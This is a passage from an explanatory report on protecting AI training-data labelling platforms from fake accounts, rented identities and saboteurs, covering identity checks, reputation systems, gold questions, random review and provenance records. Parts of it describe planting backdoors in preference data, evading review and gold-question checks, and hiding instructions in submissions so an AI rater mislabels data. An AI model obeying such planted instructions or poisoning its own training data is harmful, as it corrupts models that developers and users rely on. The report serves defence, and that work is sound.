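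Wang and colleagues propose a defence that requires real phones. When two cars are close together, Waze would tell one phone to broadcast a random network name and the other to report the name it received. This worked 98% of the time at highway speeds when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Each successful exchange links the two accounts. Simulated cars can link to one another, but they can link to real drivers only through phones that the attacker carries on the road. An algorithm then follows short random paths along these links from a few trusted points, such as known public Wi-Fi networks, and gives a low score to accounts that the paths rarely reach.

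In a simulation with 10,000 honest accounts and 1,000 false ones, the algorithm almost always scored a false account below an honest one if the attacker had only one real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 phones to make the scores no better than guesses. Small groups of false accounts were harder to find. With 20 false accounts and one phone, the algorithm scored a random false account below a random honest one 90% of the time. If Waze removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all accounts, at least 98% of the removed accounts would be honest.

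Labellers mostly work at home, so a platform can't link them in this way. But the experiment is good evidence that a phone check alone does little to stop someone from opening many accounts. A better check would require something that a program can't easily copy.

### Documents, faces and personhood credentials

Passports and faces are scarcer than phone numbers, but platforms usually check them through a camera. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI can produce images of fake IDs and that lifelike avatars can increasingly follow instructions on a video call, such as turning their heads. These checks therefore depend on the platform spotting fakes, which may get harder as AI improves.

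The paper proposes personhood credentials, digital proofs that someone is a real person. They work as follows.

1. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person and gives them at most one credential.
2. When the person joins a platform, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also supplies a pseudonym for that platform.
3. If the person tries to join again, the platform sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.
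4. Other platforms see different pseudonyms, so they can't link the person's accounts, even with the issuer's help.

The third step also makes bans harder to escape, which would have helped Scale AI with the spammers who came back after it removed them.

However, the limit applies to each issuer separately, so a platform that accepts credentials from three issuers may have to let one person open three accounts. AI developers face a similar gap because of the privacy between platforms. If a developer buys labels from three companies, one person could work for all three under different pseudonyms and cast all three votes on an item. The developer could prevent this by having the companies use one shared pseudonym for each worker, but workers would lose some privacy.

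The best-known system of this general kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris, and the company checks that the iris hasn't been registered before. Two of the three corresponding authors on Adler and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites company figures showing that about 17.9 million people have signed up for World ID. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a labelling platform that required World ID would turn away almost everyone. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places that have banned World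 or taken regulatory action against it. The company has signed up partners such as Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign, which shows commercial interest but not that the system would stop fraud by paid labellers.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes alternatives to iris scans. Humanode uses 3D images of faces, while BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on social connections and members who vouch for one another. Vouching brings back the problem that Douceur identified, because false accounts that are admitted can vouch for other false accounts.

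### Rented accounts and real groups

Idena, a blockchain project, tested its members simultaneously, as Douceur's analysis calls for. Yet *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes how Idena split into hidden pools of accounts. Organisers ran most of these pools and, at best, paid members some money for handing over their keys. By May 2022, 23 operators held roughly 40% or more of all accounts. If they had worked together on a platform with three random raters per item, they would have formed the majority on about 35% of items.

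*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Labelling platforms that check workers' identities only once have the same weakness, as the trade in rented accounts shows.

Repeated face checks make renting an account less convenient. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World ID design in which software on a secure cloud server matches the user's face and ties the result to their credential and to the service's request. But the owner of a rented account can come back for each check. At the $35 an hour that one seller quoted to AlgorithmWatch's reporters, an owner who took half the pay for an eight-hour day would earn $140 for a few face scans.

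A saboteur might not have to buy an account, and could instead earn a share of the pay by working on a rented one under another person's verified identity. There is also a market for this sort of help. *Clear Human Web* cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks.

Identity checks do even less against real people who collude, since forty verified friends have as many votes as forty fake accounts. But the organiser has to recruit them and keep them quiet. If each recruit independently has a 5% chance of reporting the scheme, a group of 16 has a 44% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 40 has only a 13% chance. Large attacks are therefore riskier, but an attack that needs five accounts is still practical.

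| Check | What it assumes | How an attacker gets around it | Burden on honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Numbers are hard to get in bulk | Disposable numbers | Small |
| ID document | The document is genuine and its owner does the work | Forged images or rented accounts | Shuts out people without papers |
| Repeated face check | The camera shows a real person who then does the work | Fake video, or an owner who returns for each check | Repeated collection of biometric data |
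| Personhood credential | Each person gets one and keeps control of it | Rented credentials, or several issuers | Shuts out people without one and gives issuers power |

### Privacy and exclusion

Stricter checks require more information from workers. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* says workers may have to provide a government ID and their location. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and suppliers such as the verification company Persona may also collect selfies, ID images and recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

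On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under European data protection law, two with the Austrian regulator and one each with those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of forcing more than 900,000 workers through "invasive biometric verification" to earn money. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), noyb also alleges that Outlier put advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, and that Scale never answered workers' requests for their own data.

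Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Fraud prevention justifies some of these practices much better than others. Face checks address a real problem, account renting. The French complaint alleges that one tool recorded cursor movements and keyboard input, which might help to detect pasted answers. But sending data about workers to TikTok, LinkedIn or Facebook, as noyb also alleges, has no obvious use in detecting whether two accounts belong to the same person. Consent is arguably a weak defence if people who refuse can't work.

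Identity checks also shut out honest people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and note that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. If a monthly face check wrongly rejects 1% of honest workers each time, independently of earlier results, about 11% will fail at least once over a year. A platform therefore needs a quick way to appeal, or it will lose honest contributors, perhaps disproportionately from groups whose judgements are already scarce in the data.

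Issuers also become a new point of weakness. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and that a hostile government could keep dissidents from getting credentials. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says that foreign adversaries might covertly acquire World IDs.

### Earning trust and abandoning bad accounts

Reputation systems give more influence or better work to accounts with good records. This relies on past behaviour predicting future behaviour, which is a reasonable assumption for a spammer who does careless work every day. But a saboteur can work honestly until the account has influence, then use that influence to corrupt the data.

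Suppose a platform suspends any account whose accuracy falls below 90%. After 500 correct labels, a saboteur can submit 55 false ones in a row before being suspended, even if the platform detects every one. Counting only the latest 50 labels would stop the saboteur at the sixth false label. But someone who submits five false labels in every 50 would stay at 90% indefinitely, and could submit 55 false labels over 550 tasks. The shorter record slows the attack and gives reviewers more time to notice it, but the platform still tolerates the same share of false labels.

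An attacker with several accounts can also use them to improve one another's records. On Waze, two "not there" responses in a row deleted a report, but a "thank you" between them kept it on the map. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore keep a false report on the map by having other simulated cars thank the account that made it. Thanks also raised a user's rank.

An attacker can replace an account that has a bad record with a new one. If newcomers start with a trust score of 0.5 and a caught spammer falls to 0.2, the spammer gains by opening another account. To remove this advantage, the platform has to give newcomers very little trust or make it difficult for the same person to rejoin. Personhood credentials would help make rejoining difficult, since a banned person would return under the same pseudonym.

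Limits on new accounts slow an attacker down but may not cost them money, because the platform would normally pay for the labels they submit in the meantime. If a platform ignores the first 200 labels from each account and each label takes a minute, preparing 16 accounts takes about 53 hours. An attacker could avoid this delay by renting accounts with good records.

These limits also affect honest newcomers. In Anthropic's 2022 red-team collection, the less active workers averaged about 28 attacks each, so a 200-item trial period would have excluded most of their attacks and made the data depend even more on the few prolific workers.

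### Gold questions

Suppose each account must correctly answer at least 16 of 20 gold questions, each with two options. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing. An honest person who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance, so the platform would wrongly reject about 43 of every 1,000 such people. A careful saboteur will pass as often as an honest person.

Someone with many accounts can easily recognise repeated gold questions. Suppose a platform with 1,000 honest contributors assigns each of 10,000 ordinary items to three random raters, and gives every account ten gold questions from a set of 100. An attacker with 40 accounts will see about 92 of the 100 gold questions at least twice, but only about 43 of the 10,000 ordinary items. The attacker can therefore answer repeated questions honestly and lie on some of the others. Using a larger set and replacing it often would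 prevent this, but trusted people would have to write and check many more questions.

Adding disputed cases would extend the test to the items where saboteurs are hardest to notice, but the developer might then reject honest people for disagreeing with its staff.

### Random review

In a random review, trusted people read a sample of ordinary submissions, so a saboteur can't know which ones they will check. If reviewers read a share r of the items and recognise a planted item with probability h when they see one, the chance that they catch at least one of n planted items is

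1 − (1 − rh)ⁿ.

If reviewers check 10% of items, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of five planted items, and they must still recognise it as wrong.

| Planted items | Reviewers recognise every one they see | They recognise half | They recognise a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 64% |
| 250 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A 10% review is therefore likely to catch at least one of 250 planted items, even if reviewers miss most of those they see. For a dataset of 100,000 items, it would take about 333 hours at two minutes per reviewed item. If reviewers delete only the planted items they find, most will stay in the dataset. With 50 planted items, about 45 would remain even if reviewers recognised every one they saw.

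The developer can get more from the same effort by reading the comparisons on some subjects more thoroughly. In the earlier example, reading all 300 comparisons on one dangerous subject would take only ten hours. The reviewers would need to know the subject well, and the developer would still need to have a random sample of the rest read, because an attacker could hide a backdoor in any subject.

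Reviewers must also be independent of the attacker. A platform that lets ordinary contributors review one another would have to assume that some reviewers are the attacker's accounts.

### Limits, delays and records

A contribution cap limits how much one account can add. Lowering the cap from 50 items to 10 raises the number of accounts needed to plant 250 items from 5 to 25. The cap works only if accounts are hard to get, so it depends on identity checks.

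Capping each worker's contributions can also exclude a lot of honest work. A limit of 100 attacks per worker would have reduced Anthropic's 38,961 attacks to at most about 12,800. Replacing the rest would have taken more than 900 additional workers who each wrote the average 28. Capping each worker's attacks per subject would exclude less, because prolific workers could continue on other subjects. It would still prevent any one person from supplying most of the data on a dangerous subject.

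Delaying the use of new data gives a platform time to discover bad accounts. If it finds 5% of the remaining false accounts each week, for instance through complaints or shared payment details, it would find about a third of them during an eight-week delay before training. However, the preference data would then compare replies from an older version of the model. A developer that collects weekly batches to correct its latest model might not be able to wait that long.

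Delays and reviews are much more useful if the developer keeps provenance records, which show where each item came from and what happened to it. A useful record would include the account, the labelling company, the time, the reviewers and every training run that used the item. When a reviewer finds one planted example, the developer can check everything else from that account and from accounts linked to it. These records contain personal information, so the developer should restrict access and may not be able to publish them.

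The records also let a developer train a reward model without one group's data and compare it with the original. If the original scores answers about a certain drug oddly and the new one doesn't, the group's labels on that subject are worth checking. But if an attacker's accounts are spread evenly over ten groups, removing one group still leaves 225 of 250 planted examples. Grouping by labelling company, sign-up date or payment details is more likely to put an attacker's accounts in the same group. The comparison also reveals a backdoor only if the developer tests prompts containing its trigger, which the developer is unlikely to guess.

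A more expensive option is to train nine reward models, each on data from a separate group, and follow the majority. An attacker with accounts in four groups couldn't outvote the other five as long as those agreed. However, each model would probably make more mistakes because it would learn from only a ninth of the data. An attacker with many accounts could also get into most of the groups.

### Vetted experts and AI raters

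A developer can also replace the open crowd with a small group of experts. Experts are better at recognising a dangerous recipe or a subtle factual error, and checking qualifications makes it hard for one person to pose as twenty chemists. However, former workers on Scale AI's project for Google said nobody checked qualifications.

However, each member of a small group has more influence. If twenty experts supply equal shares of a dataset, each controls 5% of it, the share at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived reinforcement learning. In the invented dataset with 320 equal contributors, an attacker needs 16 accounts to control the same share. If each of those contributors independently had a 1% chance of being a saboteur, there would be about three saboteurs on average, and the chance of 16 or more would be practically zero. A crowd is therefore less vulnerable than a small group of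 experts to saboteurs who act alone, but more vulnerable to one person with many accounts. Experts may also have similar education and backgrounds, which makes them poor substitutes for the public on questions such as whether a phrase is insulting.

AI raters don't need accounts or pay, and a developer can test them as often as it likes. But copies of the same model don't provide independent opinions. If three people each make mistakes on 10% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. The majority vote of three identical copies with the same error rate is still wrong on 10%. The copies also apply one view of what is harmful to every item, so minority judgements disappear unless the developer includes them.

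A single fault in an AI rater can affect the whole dataset. An attacker might hide instructions in a submission, as Huang and colleagues did to make a language model write mislabelled training examples. The rater may also have been trained on poisoned human preferences and reproduce them in its ratings. Using an AI rater alongside human raters seems safer than using it alone. The developer could send items on which the two disagree to a trusted reviewer and still check a random sample of the rest.

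Laboratories' disclosures from 2025 and 2026 contain more information about who supplies human data than about how well anyone screens it. Anthropic admitted that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, which suggests that the vendors' vetting had gaps. Mercor says it removes contractors who misuse AI, but that doesn't show how many it misses.

A developer could measure how well a vendor catches malicious contributors by paying trusted people to apply for the work and submit harmless planted examples, which the developer would remove before training. If the vendor caught none of 20 testers, its chance of catching any one of them would probably be below 14%.
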